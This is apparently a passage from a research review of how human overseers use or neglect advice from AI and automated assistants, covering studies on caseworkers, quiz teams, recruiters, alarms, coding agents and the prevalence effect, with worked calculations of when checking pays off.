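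The gap between the chatbot's accuracy and the caseworkers' score can widen even if the caseworkers' behaviour doesn't change. Suppose they always score 73% on questions with a right suggestion and 18.5% on questions with a wrong one, which were the averages on the questions that the researchers used to compare the two. Each extra point of chatbot accuracy then adds only about 0.54 points to their score, and with a perfect chatbot they would still fall 27 points short of a perfect score. The gap grows because caseworkers who reject the same share of good advice reject more of it in total when the chatbot gives more. They may therefore have been just as sceptical of better chatbots as of worse ones.

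### What right and wrong suggestions did

To compare suggestions fairly, the researchers looked only at the 35 questions that appeared with a wrong suggestion for at least some caseworkers. They rated each question easy, medium or hard based on how well the caseworkers without a chatbot had answered it.

| Questions | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion | Mistakes that right suggestions corrected | Right answers that wrong suggestions spoiled |
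|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 29.7% | 85.4% | 42% | 60% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 22.2% | 79.1% | 55% | 59% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 13.2% | 67.7% | 58% | 41% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 18.5% | 72.9% | 56% | 51% |

On easy questions, caseworkers' accuracy was 75.0% without a suggestion from the chatbot and 29.7% with a wrong one, so most of those shown a wrong suggestion would have answered correctly without it. The paper describes this as a fall of about two-thirds, though these figures give 60%. The estimate rests on four questions and may be slightly too large. Questions were classed by difficulty using the unaided group's answers, which tends to put questions that group got right by luck among the easy ones. On medium questions, accuracy fell similarly, from 53.9% to 22.2%.

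Correct suggestions from the chatbot helped caseworkers most on hard questions, where they tripled accuracy. But caseworkers also left them unused most often on those questions. Even when the chatbot gave the correct answer, caseworkers missed 32% of hard questions, compared with 15% of easy ones.

The last two columns of the table show the share of caseworkers' would-be mistakes that a right suggestion corrected, and the share of their would-be right answers that a wrong suggestion spoiled. These are estimates, because they compare different groups of people and assume that a right suggestion never led anyone to abandon a right answer. Over all 35 questions, the two shares are 56% and 51%. When the chatbot contradicted the answer they would have given alone, caseworkers therefore followed it about half the time, and nearly as often when it was wrong as when it was right. The participants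 in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment followed such advice less often (30% and 28%) but were no better at distinguishing right advice from wrong.

Caseworkers could not judge the chatbot's overall accuracy either. At the end, they estimated on average that 76% of its suggestions had been correct, but individual estimates had almost no correlation with the true figures (0.04). How often caseworkers agreed with the chatbot did not differ significantly with its accuracy and depended much more on the person. A caseworker whose past rate of agreement was one percentage point higher was about 0.7 percentage points more likely to agree with the next suggestion.

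Caseworkers benefited from trusting the chatbot whether or not the trust had any basis. Among caseworkers whose chatbots were equally accurate, those who thought theirs was better scored higher. Even the worst chatbot was about as accurate as an unaided caseworker, so following it more often usually helped. Years of experience made little difference.

### How far people fall short of the ideal

In the caseworker experiment, nobody knew how accurate the chatbot was. In a simpler laboratory task, the assistant's accuracy is known, and researchers can calculate exactly how well a person and the assistant could do together.

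In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) ran three experiments in which a total of 113 students and other adults viewed images of blue and orange dots. In each image, every dot had a 52% chance of being one colour and a 48% chance of being the other, and participants had to say which colour was dominant. In half of the scored trials, an automated aid gave its answer first. Participants knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, and after every trial they learned whether their own answer had been correct.

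The researchers measured performance as sensitivity, or *d′*, which is the standard measure of how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate).

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A *d′* of 0 means the person is guessing, and a *d′* of 5 is nearly perfect. The aid's *d′* was 3, while people working alone had a *d′* of about 2, or roughly 84% correct.

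If the person and the aid make their errors independently, the best possible strategy is to average the strength of evidence that each has, giving more weight to the more sensitive of the two. The resulting sensitivity is

√(*d′*person² + *d′*aid²) = √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6,

which is about 96% correct. An ideal overseer would therefore beat the aid by three points. Real participants got about 90%, so the aid helped them, but they would have done better still by repeating its answer every time.

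The researchers compared people's performance with seven strategies. The table shows each strategy's predicted sensitivity minus the sensitivity people achieved, across all three experiments.

| Strategy | What the person does | Predicted minus observed *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages both sets of evidence, with the best weights | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Averages both sets of evidence equally | +0.92 |
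| Optimal contingent criterion | Needs less evidence to agree with the aid than to disagree, by exactly the right amount | +0.69 |
| No/no | Answers "orange" if either of them does | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Always follows whichever is better on average | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Lets the aid settle 93% of disagreements, chosen at random | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles every disagreement by tossing a coin | −0.27 |

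Only coin flipping was clearly worse than what people did, but it comes close to matching the caseworkers' scores. If they had tossed a coin whenever they disagreed with the chatbot, they would have scored 69% when its suggestions were right and 19% when they were wrong. They actually scored 73% and 18.5%.

Several changes that might have helped people use the aid's advice did not. In two of the three experiments, the aid also displayed a number showing how strong its evidence was. Participants could have followed the aid when the number was high and trusted their own eyes when it was low, but those who saw the number gained no more from the aid than those who did not. Adding points for right answers and deductions for wrong ones made no clear difference. Bartlett and McCarley later changed the format in which the aid presented its advice and found no effect on how much people depended on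 it (*No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*).

*Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found the same inefficiency in face comparison as in the coloured-dot task, and lists earlier reports of it from visual search, target detection and numerical estimation. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) varied both the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty among 127 participants. Performance was always below the optimum, and furthest below it when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. This matches the caseworkers' widening gap and their losses on hard questions. The paper attributes the pattern to people failing to depend more on an aid as it improves or as they need it more.

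### Quiz teams that rarely missed good advice

People do not always leave this much correct advice unused. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with 16 AI systems. Before each round, each team picked two of the systems as teammates, at first knowing only their nicknames.

In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw an answer from each AI teammate with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and an AI teammate picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, slightly more than the 77.6% teams would have reached by always picking a correct AI answer when there was one.

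The researchers report that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help and that the AI systems misled them 1.7% of the time. The first rate is a share of the questions on which the team was wrong at first and an AI teammate was right. The second is a share of all questions on which the team was right at first, including those where neither AI teammate gave a wrong answer and so neither could have misled anyone. Because the denominators differ, the rates don't show that players were more prone to disuse than to misuse. They do suggest that teams lost more correct answers to disuse in total. Out of 1,000 questions, teams would have about 384 opportunities for help and miss 15 of them. They would be right at first on 428 and be misled on 7 of those.

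Teams missed correct advice and abandoned correct first answers much more often when AI teammates supported a wrong answer. When one AI teammate agreed with the team's wrong answer, the team missed correct advice 64.5% of the time. When both AI teammates agreed on the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct first answer more than 10% of the time.

In another part of the game, the AI systems could answer by themselves, and a wrong answer could lose the team points and its chance at the question. A team could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game. One system answered with 90% confidence that a question about Christ was about "Willy Wonka", and its team immediately asked to mute it. Eight of the nine teams gained points from muting, and those eight gained 79% of what they could have with perfect foresight. But about 73% of mutings came too late. Another 18% came too early, by an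 average of almost ten questions in a game of twenty, and each of these wasted more than a late muting did.

### Which explanations fit?

Gosciak and colleagues believe that the caseworkers' losses came from a lack of trust. People may lose trust in an assistant when they see it make mistakes, and then reject its good advice too. That explanation fits the early mutings in the quiz but not the caseworkers' results. Nineteen caseworkers had a perfect chatbot, and another 15 had one that made a single error, at question 43 or 44 of 45, so none of these 34 people could have seen a wrong suggestion in the first 42 questions. Caseworkers with the perfect chatbot still fell 35 points short on hard questions, so disuse does not require real errors. Imagined errors may be enough, because someone who has misunderstood a rule will see a correct statement of it as a mistake.

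A few caseworkers probably arrived with a general distrust of chatbots, but only about one in ten had a negative view of them beforehand, and three-quarters of those who used the simulated chatbot rated it very or extremely helpful. It seems possible to like an assistant and still reject much of its correct advice.

Inattention is easier to test. Midway through the questions, the researchers included one that told caseworkers to choose a particular wrong answer, and 37% failed to do so. Excluding these people hardly shrinks the gap, which suggests they were not responsible for the losses. With high-accuracy chatbots, the caseworkers who passed the check scored 76.6%, against 76.3% for everyone. Tiredness is not a good explanation either, since scores with a chatbot rose slightly over the 45 questions while scores without one fell. However, a single check is a crude measure of attention, and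 people may read a suggestion without thinking hard about it. Bartlett and McCarley similarly suspect that participants in their own experiments ignored the aid's strength ratings to avoid the effort of using them.

Overseers' confidence in their own answers probably matters a good deal. It would explain why most of Dzindolet and colleagues' students preferred their own answers to those of a better detector. The quiz provides more direct evidence. Teams that had no first answer or were unsure of it adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time. When an AI teammate confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team mostly kept it.

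The caseworkers' results are harder to interpret because nobody asked them how confident they were. On hard questions, the unaided group scored 22%, no better than guessing. Caseworkers who knew they were guessing would have had good reason to follow the chatbot, yet correct suggestions fixed only 58% of the caseworkers' mistakes. Either many of them held firm but mistaken beliefs about the rules, or they were reluctant to follow the chatbot even when they were guessing. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but one that recorded each caseworker's first answer and their confidence in it could.

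The dot experiments leave the same question open, because two accounts fitted Bartlett and McCarley's data almost equally well. In one, people adjust toward the aid's advice but only about half as far as they should, so they override it mainly when their own impression is strong. In the other, each person defers to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, however confident they are, and that share varies between people from almost none to almost all. Bartlett and McCarley preferred the first account because the second requires people to have no common tendency, which they found implausible. In the caseworker data, each person's past agreement strongly predicted their future agreement. This gives the second account some support, but it could also mean that some people were consistently more confident than others.

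The remaining explanation is that overseers cannot tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Caseworkers clearly could not, since their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, and they deferred to right and wrong suggestions at similar rates. The suggestions cited no sources, so caseworkers had little to check them against. But this inability cannot explain disuse by itself, because an overseer who cannot judge advice does best by always following a more accurate assistant. Overseers who reject its advice half the time must also be unaware that it is more accurate, or be unwilling to act on that knowledge.

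Ignorance of this kind could explain much of the caseworkers' behaviour, though probably not all of it. On average, they thought the chatbot was right 76% of the time and said they had used 70% of its suggestions. That resembles probability matching, in which people follow a source about as often as they think it is right. This is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell which suggestions are wrong, because they will reject some right ones too. The dot experiments are stronger evidence that ignorance is not the only cause, since participants knew the aid's accuracy, received feedback on every answer and still gave its advice too little weight.

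The quiz players had advantages that may explain why they did so much better. They often knew that they did not know an answer. They could also compare two AI answers and read the reasons for them, and a good player may recognise a correct answer they could not have produced. They also improved with practice. When the AI teammates disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the correct answer rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. The confidence scores do not explain the teams' success, because teams rarely cited them as a reason for changing their answer and were right only 52.3% of the time when they did.

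### When disuse is a reasonable price

An overseer who never rejects anything is no safeguard, and one who sometimes rejects wrong answers will sometimes reject right ones by mistake. Some disuse may therefore be a fair price for independent checking. With *r*, *o* and *u* as before (reliability, over-reliance rate and under-reliance rate), overriding the assistant improves accuracy on yes-or-no decisions, compared with accepting everything, only when

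(1 − *r*)(1 − *o*) > *ru*.

The left side is the share of cases in which the overseer corrects an error, and the right side is the share in which they introduce one. As *r* rises, an overseer must reject good advice less often to be worth having.

The caseworkers fell far short of this standard. On the 35 questions used for comparison, they gave the right answer 18.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong and a wrong answer 27.1% of the time when it was right. With a chatbot that was 90% accurate on such questions, they would correct about 2 errors in every 100 questions and introduce about 24. Their independence would be justified only if an error from the chatbot did about 13 times as much harm as one of their own. Some wrong answers do hurt clients more than others, but the same bad advice about food assistance does a client as much harm whether it comes from a caseworker or a chatbot.

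Doubting a correct suggestion does less harm if the overseer can check it instead of replacing it with a guess. The researchers had asked caseworkers not to look things up, but at work, someone who doubted a suggestion could open the policy manual. An unfounded doubt would then take a few minutes to resolve instead of leading to a wrong answer. The disuse measured in the experiment may therefore overstate the harm that the same doubts would do in a real office, provided that caseworkers have time to follow them up.

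Whether it is a mistake to leave correct advice unused also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A baggage screener might have an assistant that is right about 98% of bags. Suppose the screener catches 60% of the assistant's errors but needlessly opens 10% of the bags it judged correctly. Out of 1,000 bags, the screener would catch 12 errors and open 98 bags needlessly, or about eight for each error caught. This lowers overall accuracy, but if the errors are missed weapons and a search takes two minutes, few people would object. Gosciak and colleagues make a similar distinction for benefits advice. On the questions that matter most to a client, such as whether they are eligible at all, they suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot, and should verify what they say and cite a source for it.

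## Do overseers check less as errors become rarer?

An overseer who stops doubting a good assistant tends to catch a smaller share of its errors, and that share usually shrinks as errors become rarer. The overseer may skip the check because it seldom turns up an error, or may check and still overlook the error, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). Doubting a good assistant too much is also a problem, because the overseer then rejects correct answers.

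If an overseer checks a share *s* of the wrong outputs, and checking catches a share *d* of the errors in them, the share of errors missed is 1 − *sd*. An overseer who checks half of the wrong outputs and catches 80% of the errors in them misses 60% of all errors. If *s* falls to 25% and *d* to 60%, the overseer misses 85%. A rule that makes staff open every file raises *s* but not *d*.

### When skipping a check makes sense

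Checking less can be rational when errors are rare, as Lijo's threshold showed. How rare they have to be depends on the stakes. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) note in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* that some theorists also consider it adaptive to verify an assistant less when it has a good record.

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error wastes 100 minutes. The check is worth making only if the error rate is above 2.5%, so an overseer who skips it at an error rate of 1% is making a reasonable choice, even though they will miss every error. But if each missed error wastes 1,000 minutes, the threshold falls to 0.25%, and skipping the check at 1% is complacent.

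According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, researchers have often measured complacency simply by missed or very late detections. A missed error alone doesn't show that the overseer checked too little.

Skipping checks and overlooking errors can reinforce each other. In the example, a check at an error rate of 3% takes 2 minutes and saves 2.4 on average. If the rarity of errors also lowers the share that a check catches from 80% to 60%, the same check saves only 1.8 minutes and is no longer worth making.

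Checks can also reveal that the assistant has become worse, a benefit the calculation leaves out. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2026), in which 60 people worked with an aid that started at 75% or 90% reliability and then either stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points. When the drop was small, people were less likely to report a failure if the aid had started at 90%. Yet a drop from 90% to 85% increases errors by half, while a drop from 75% to 70% increases them by only a fifth. Some of the difference may come from a general reluctance to report faults in a good aid, whether or not it has changed.

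### Why people overlook rare targets

To study overlooking separately from skipping, researchers need a task in which people must judge every case. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) used one in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. Their participants looked at images of white blood cells, not an assistant's work, and decided whether each cell was a blast (in this task, a cancerous cell).

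The researchers first reanalysed an older experiment with 57 students, who knew what share of the images in each block were blasts. When 10% were blasts, students missed 51% of them. As blasts became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose.

A good judge would also make some of this shift. If misses and false alarms are equally bad and a share *p* of cases are targets, the most accurate policy is to answer "target" only when the evidence favours a target by more than (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* to 1. Any evidence in favour is enough when half the cases are targets, but it has to be stronger than 9 to 1 when 10% are. The table applies this rule to an ideal judge with a sensitivity (*d′*) of 2, which is about what people achieved alone in the coloured-dot experiments.

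| Share of cases that are targets | Targets missed | False alarm rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| 20% | 38% | 5% | 89% |
| 10% | 54% | 2% | 93% |

A judge can therefore miss more than half of the rare targets and still be as accurate as possible. This policy is wrong only if a miss does more harm than a false alarm, as with a cancer or a weapon. If a miss is *L* times as bad, the required evidence falls to (1 − *p*) ÷ *pL*. With 10% targets and misses nine times as bad, the judge should go back to accepting any evidence in favour, and would miss only 16% of the targets.

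Epping and colleagues describe the prevalence effect as a systematic bias, citing earlier work that found distortions both in how people evaluate evidence and in how readily they answer "yes". We can't tell from the 51% miss rate alone whether people were biased or sensibly cautious, but the misses matter either way to anyone relying on people to find rare errors.

### Pooling, feedback and recalibration

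Asking several people and taking the majority view does not always help. In the student data, majorities of seven usually made fewer errors than individuals, but at 10% prevalence they missed even more blasts. A majority vote amplifies whichever answer is more common. If each person has a 30% chance of missing a particular blast, a majority of seven will miss it 13% of the time, but if each has a 60% chance, the majority will miss it 71% of the time.

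Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants again looked for blasts, which made up 20% of the unlabelled images. A third of the images they saw had known answers, and participants received feedback and scores only on those. The researchers varied whether blasts made up 20% or 50% of the feedback images, and whether participants gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability.

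With 20% blasts in the feedback, the miss rates were roughly as follows.

| Source of the label | Blasts missed |
|---|---|
| One person, yes/no or probability | 35–40% |
| One person, recalibrated probability | 58% |
| Nine people, yes/no answers pooled | 28% |
| Nine people, recalibrated probabilities averaged | 55% |
| Nine people, the same average recalibrated again | 9% |

Pooling yes/no answers reduced misses but did not remove them. An image-recognition model trained on the pooled answers missed 24% of blasts. Averaging the original probabilities did much better than pooling, probably because an average includes a hesitant answer of 40%, which a yes/no format records as a "no".

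Recalibration adjusts a stated probability *p* to a new value *f* with the formula

ln(*f* ÷ (1 − *f*)) = *α* ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) + *β*.

The researchers chose *α* and *β* to fit the images with known answers. Applying this to each person separately raised misses to 58% but cut false alarms from 10–15% to about 3%, so total errors fell from between 15 and 20 per 100 images to about 14. When blasts are uncommon and people have modest skill at identifying them, "probably not" is often a well-calibrated answer even when the cell is a blast.

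Averages of nine such cautious answers were consistently too low. In one set of labels, about three-quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. Recalibrating the averages raised many of these images above 50%, so misses fell to 9% while false alarms stayed near 3%.

Balanced feedback, in which half of the feedback images were blasts, also reduced misses even though the unlabelled images were the same, but it increased false alarms. Because there were four healthy cells for every blast, a one-point rise in the false alarm rate adds as many errors as a four-point rise in the miss rate. Balanced feedback is therefore worthwhile only if a miss is considerably worse than a false alarm.

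These results come from one task. Recalibration requires cases with known answers, and it also requires someone to have looked at every case, because it cannot recover errors in outputs that nobody opened. Few workplaces can assign nine overseers to each output.

### Monitoring more reliable assistants

Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey ran a flight simulation with four alarms of different reliability. Their results allow a rough estimate of how many malfunctions people caught that an alarm had missed. If participants dealt with every malfunction the alarm signalled, they must have detected the others without its help.

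| Malfunctions the alarm signalled | Share of its misses that people caught | Malfunctions left undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 70% | 9.3% |
| 75% | 70% | 7.5% |
| 87.5% | 46% | 6.7% |
| 93.75% | 33% | 4.2% |

People with the best alarm caught about a third of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about two-thirds for people with the worst alarm. Even so, fewer than half as many malfunctions went undetected with the best alarm as with the worst. The estimates are slightly too low if participants sometimes failed to act on a signal, and the last is based on only 39 missed malfunctions among 13 people.

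Equipment in real use usually fails far less often than this. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while they watched several displays for failures. They also tested whether people would notice a single failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. Monitoring also got worse as people gained experience with the system, and was worse when the displays were more demanding to monitor. As reliability rose, trust rose and monitoring declined. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, also found that people who reported more trust in automation monitored it less well.

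If only one failure occurs in three sessions, each participant provides little data, and those who check will almost never find a failure. Whether participants who check less are complacent depends on whether they should behave as if a real aircraft were at stake. Comparing people who monitor automation with people who do the same job by hand gives better evidence of complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people working manually. In Onnasch and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants with the worst alarm watched the gauges about as well as those with no alarm. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, a flight-simulation study with 40 people, reports that detection also depended on whether reliability stayed constant or changed.

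Higher reliability does not always make people accept more wrong advice. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, with a recommender that was 65% or 90% reliable. Overall, reliability had no significant effect on how often they rejected a wrong recommendation. It made a difference only among people who could see in detail how the recommender had calculated its scores. They rejected 76% of wrong recommendations from the less reliable recommender and 65% from the more reliable one. People may have used the detail to find errors when they expected them and left some of it unread when they did not, but this is a guess because the researchers did not track what participants looked at.

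People can also be slow to respond when a familiar system fails. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, a driving system worked reliably over repeated drives and then failed at the end of the last one. Nineteen of 22 drivers intervened only after they had passed a speed limit sign and were driving too fast. Eight of those 19 came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two drivers hit an obstacle. The study did not include a comparison with drivers new to the system, so the late reactions cannot be attributed to the reliable drives.

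Overseers also miss many errors when errors are common. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six programming tasks with an AI coding agent, which writes and edits code by itself. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it passed the check despite a hidden defect. Participants knew the check covered only basic functions. They fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Two-thirds of the agent's first attempts were faulty, so rarity can't explain these misses. A passed check seems to have been enough to reassure people.

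Even one success may make an overseer less vigilant. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the 11 cases came from only six people. In separate interviews, a regular user of AI described the same change: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

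Participants missed errors in both ways in the coding tasks. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 on tasks where they fixed it, though fixing code also takes time. Some participants who missed defects did check, but ran tests that could not expose the defect or misread the evidence. The share of hidden defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions did. Practice may explain part of that gain.

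### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* makes the best-known claim that a better assistant can produce worse decisions. In its model, a recruiter judging a candidate can follow the AI system without effort, or spend an amount of effort *C* to find the right answer for certain. The recruiter makes the effort only when the chance that the AI is wrong about this candidate is greater than *C*. The recruiter makes no mistakes if the AI is useless, because they investigate everyone, or if it is perfect, because every recommendation is right. Between these extremes, the recruiter accepts some recommendations that turn out to be wrong.

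If avoiding the effort of checking is worth a tenth as much to the recruiter as a correct decision, the recruiter follows the AI only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. Accuracy can therefore fall as low as 90%. This is not complacency, because the saved effort is worth more to the recruiter than the lost accuracy. The employer may disagree, because the employer doesn't do the checking.

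In the model, effort always leads to the right answer. Dell'Acqua argues that the tension would remain if effort only made the right answer more likely, but the argument still requires recruiters who can improve on the AI when they try.

He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whether the candidate's mathematical ability was above a threshold. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so he knew the right answers. Each recruiter had either no AI or an AI that was 75%, 85% or 100% accurate, and knew which they had. They practised on the first 12 applications with feedback. The main results cover the other 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

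| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score on a 10-point scale | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

The 10-point scale combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. On this scale, recruiters with the 75% accurate AI scored about a fifth of a point higher than those with the 85% accurate one, a difference of borderline statistical significance (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). When decisions were scored only as right or wrong, the difference was one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52).

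The difference in time is much clearer, but the paper's title misdescribes it. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the 75% accurate AI took ten seconds longer. The weaker AI seems to have made people work harder, and there is little sign that the better one made them less attentive.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters with the high-quality AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the others read that theirs had performed "well" and made "some". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of the words. Recruiters with the high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than those with no AI, though the difference was not significant. Collins quotes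 a popular retelling in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, according to which they made worse ones.

Collins mainly objects that neither group improved on its AI. Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI matched it, and those with the 85% accurate AI fell more than ten percentage points short of it. Accepting every recommendation would have given the second group 85%, so the shortfall came from rejecting correct advice. Even recruiters with a perfect AI made the wrong decision about 15% of the time. Disuse therefore led these recruiters to more wrong decisions than inattention did.

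### When the assistant does more of the job

Whatever its error rate, an assistant can also reduce an overseer's involvement by taking over more of the work of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments ranked the systems within each experiment by their degree of automation and by how well people performed with them, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1.

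More automation went with better performance while the system worked (0.51, from 16 experiments) and worse performance when it failed and people had to take over (−0.34, from nine). People also tended to be less aware of the situation with more automation (−0.29). The trade-off was much stronger in experiments that compared a system that only analysed information with one that also chose the action (0.68 while the system worked and −0.90 when it failed). People who still have to choose the action must keep track of the situation, which probably makes it easier for them to take over.

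The ranks treat statistically insignificant differences as ties, so they show the direction of the trade-off but not its size. The failures were also complete breakdowns, which are easier to notice than a plausible wrong answer. Whether the better routine performance makes up for the worse response to failure depends on how often failures happen, as does the number of errors an overseer lets through.

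### How many errors slip through

The number of the assistant's errors that escape the overseer is

cases × error rate × share missed.

| | Less reliable assistant | More reliable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 2% |
| Errors in 1,000 cases | 100 | 20 |
| Share the overseer misses | 40% | 90% |
| Errors that slip through | 40 | 18 |

The overseer of the better assistant has almost stopped catching errors, yet fewer than half as many get through.

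More generally, suppose that errors become *k* times rarer and the share the overseer misses rises from *m* to *m′*. The number of missed errors is then multiplied by *m′* ÷ (*km*), so it rises only if *m′* is greater than *km*. Since *m′* cannot exceed 100%, this is possible only if *m* was less than 1 ÷ *k*. For the number of missed errors to rise, the overseer must have been missing less than 20% of errors if they become five times rarer, or less than 10% if they become ten times rarer.

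The main concern is therefore careful overseers, who could let more errors through if they check less as the assistant improves. An overseer who misses 10% of 100 errors lets 10 through. If the assistant improves and makes only 20 errors, but the overseer now misses 90% of them, 18 get through. Missing more than half of the 20 would be enough to let more errors through than before.

The alarm experiment is an example of the safer case. People with the worst alarm overlooked about 30% of the malfunctions it missed. The best alarm missed only a fifth as many, so people would have overlooked fewer in total even if they had overlooked every one. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, the share of wrong recommendations that people accepted rose from 24% to 35% when they could see the detailed calculations. With that rise, people would still accept fewer wrong recommendations in total if the number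 of wrong recommendations fell by at least a third.

The recruiter experiment may be an exception. Recruiters followed about half of the wrong recommendations from the 85% accurate AI, or roughly 72 per 1,000 candidates, but only about 5% of those from the 75% accurate AI, or about 13 per 1,000. These estimates come from subtracting the share of recommendations followed from the share of correct decisions. Both shares include correct recommendations that recruiters followed, so the difference is the wrong recommendations they rejected minus the wrong ones they followed. It is close to zero for the 85% accurate AI and 22 percentage points for the 75% accurate AI.

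That 5% is hard to believe, because recruiters working alone were wrong 28% of the time and the instructions described the AI's mistakes as close calls. The published rates are also adjusted estimates that may not be exactly consistent with each other. Still, they suggest that recruiters accepted more wrong recommendations from the better AI. The total number of wrong decisions was nearly the same, at about 256 and 246 per 1,000, because recruiters with the weaker AI rejected more of its correct recommendations. Counting only the wrong recommendations that recruiters accepted would therefore have made the weaker AI look far better than the other.

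The formula also treats all errors as equally severe. In the example with 40 and 18 errors, the better assistant does more harm if its remaining errors are on average more than 2.2 times as damaging, which could happen if the improvement removed mostly trivial mistakes. The caseload may also change. If an organisation triples it in response to the better assistant, overseers miss 54 errors instead of 40, even though each case is safer.

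Finally, comparing two assistants cannot show that either is better than having no assistant. If a person working alone would make 15 errors in the same 1,000 cases, both assistants in the example lead to more errors, even before counting the correct outputs that the overseer rejects.

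## Are false alarms or misses worse for oversight?

An error rate counts false alarms and misses together, but they affect overseers differently. False alarms give people a reason to doubt the assistant when it raises an alert, while misses give them a reason to doubt it when it doesn't. Two assistants with the same error rate can therefore lead overseers to make opposite mistakes.

### Compliance and reliance on silence

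*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance, which is acting on a warning system's alert, from reliance, which is not acting because the system has given no alert. Most researchers now use "reliance" for following any kind of advice, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for what Meyer meant.

*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) restates Meyer's rule for an ideal overseer. Compliance with alerts should depend only on the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are true), and reliance on silence should depend only on the negative predictive value (the share of silences that are right). Once an alert has sounded, the assistant's misses don't matter, because a miss can happen only when the assistant is silent. False alarms are likewise irrelevant during silence, since they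 occur only when an alert sounds.

The rule assumes that the overseer knows both values. Someone new to an assistant might reasonably take a string of false alarms as a sign that the whole system is faulty, and start to also doubt it when it raises no alarm.

### Two alarms that were both 60% reliable

*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people follow the rule. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge for failures. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Participants had to combine two indicators and work out whether the total lay outside a safe range that changed every 30 seconds.

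One group had no alarm and one had a perfect alarm. The other two groups had alarms that were right on 48 of the 80 scored trials, and participants in those groups knew which kind of error their alarm made.

| Alarm | True alerts | False alarms | Misses | Correct silences | Alerts that were true | Silences that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 56% | 100% |
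| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 | 100% | 56% |

An ideal overseer of the first alarm would check every alert but ignore the gauge when the alarm is silent. With the second alarm, they would act on every alert immediately and watch the gauge the rest of the time.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to failures (*d′*) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
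| Response time when the alarm correctly sounded | 0.91 s | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Tracking error before any alert or failure | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |

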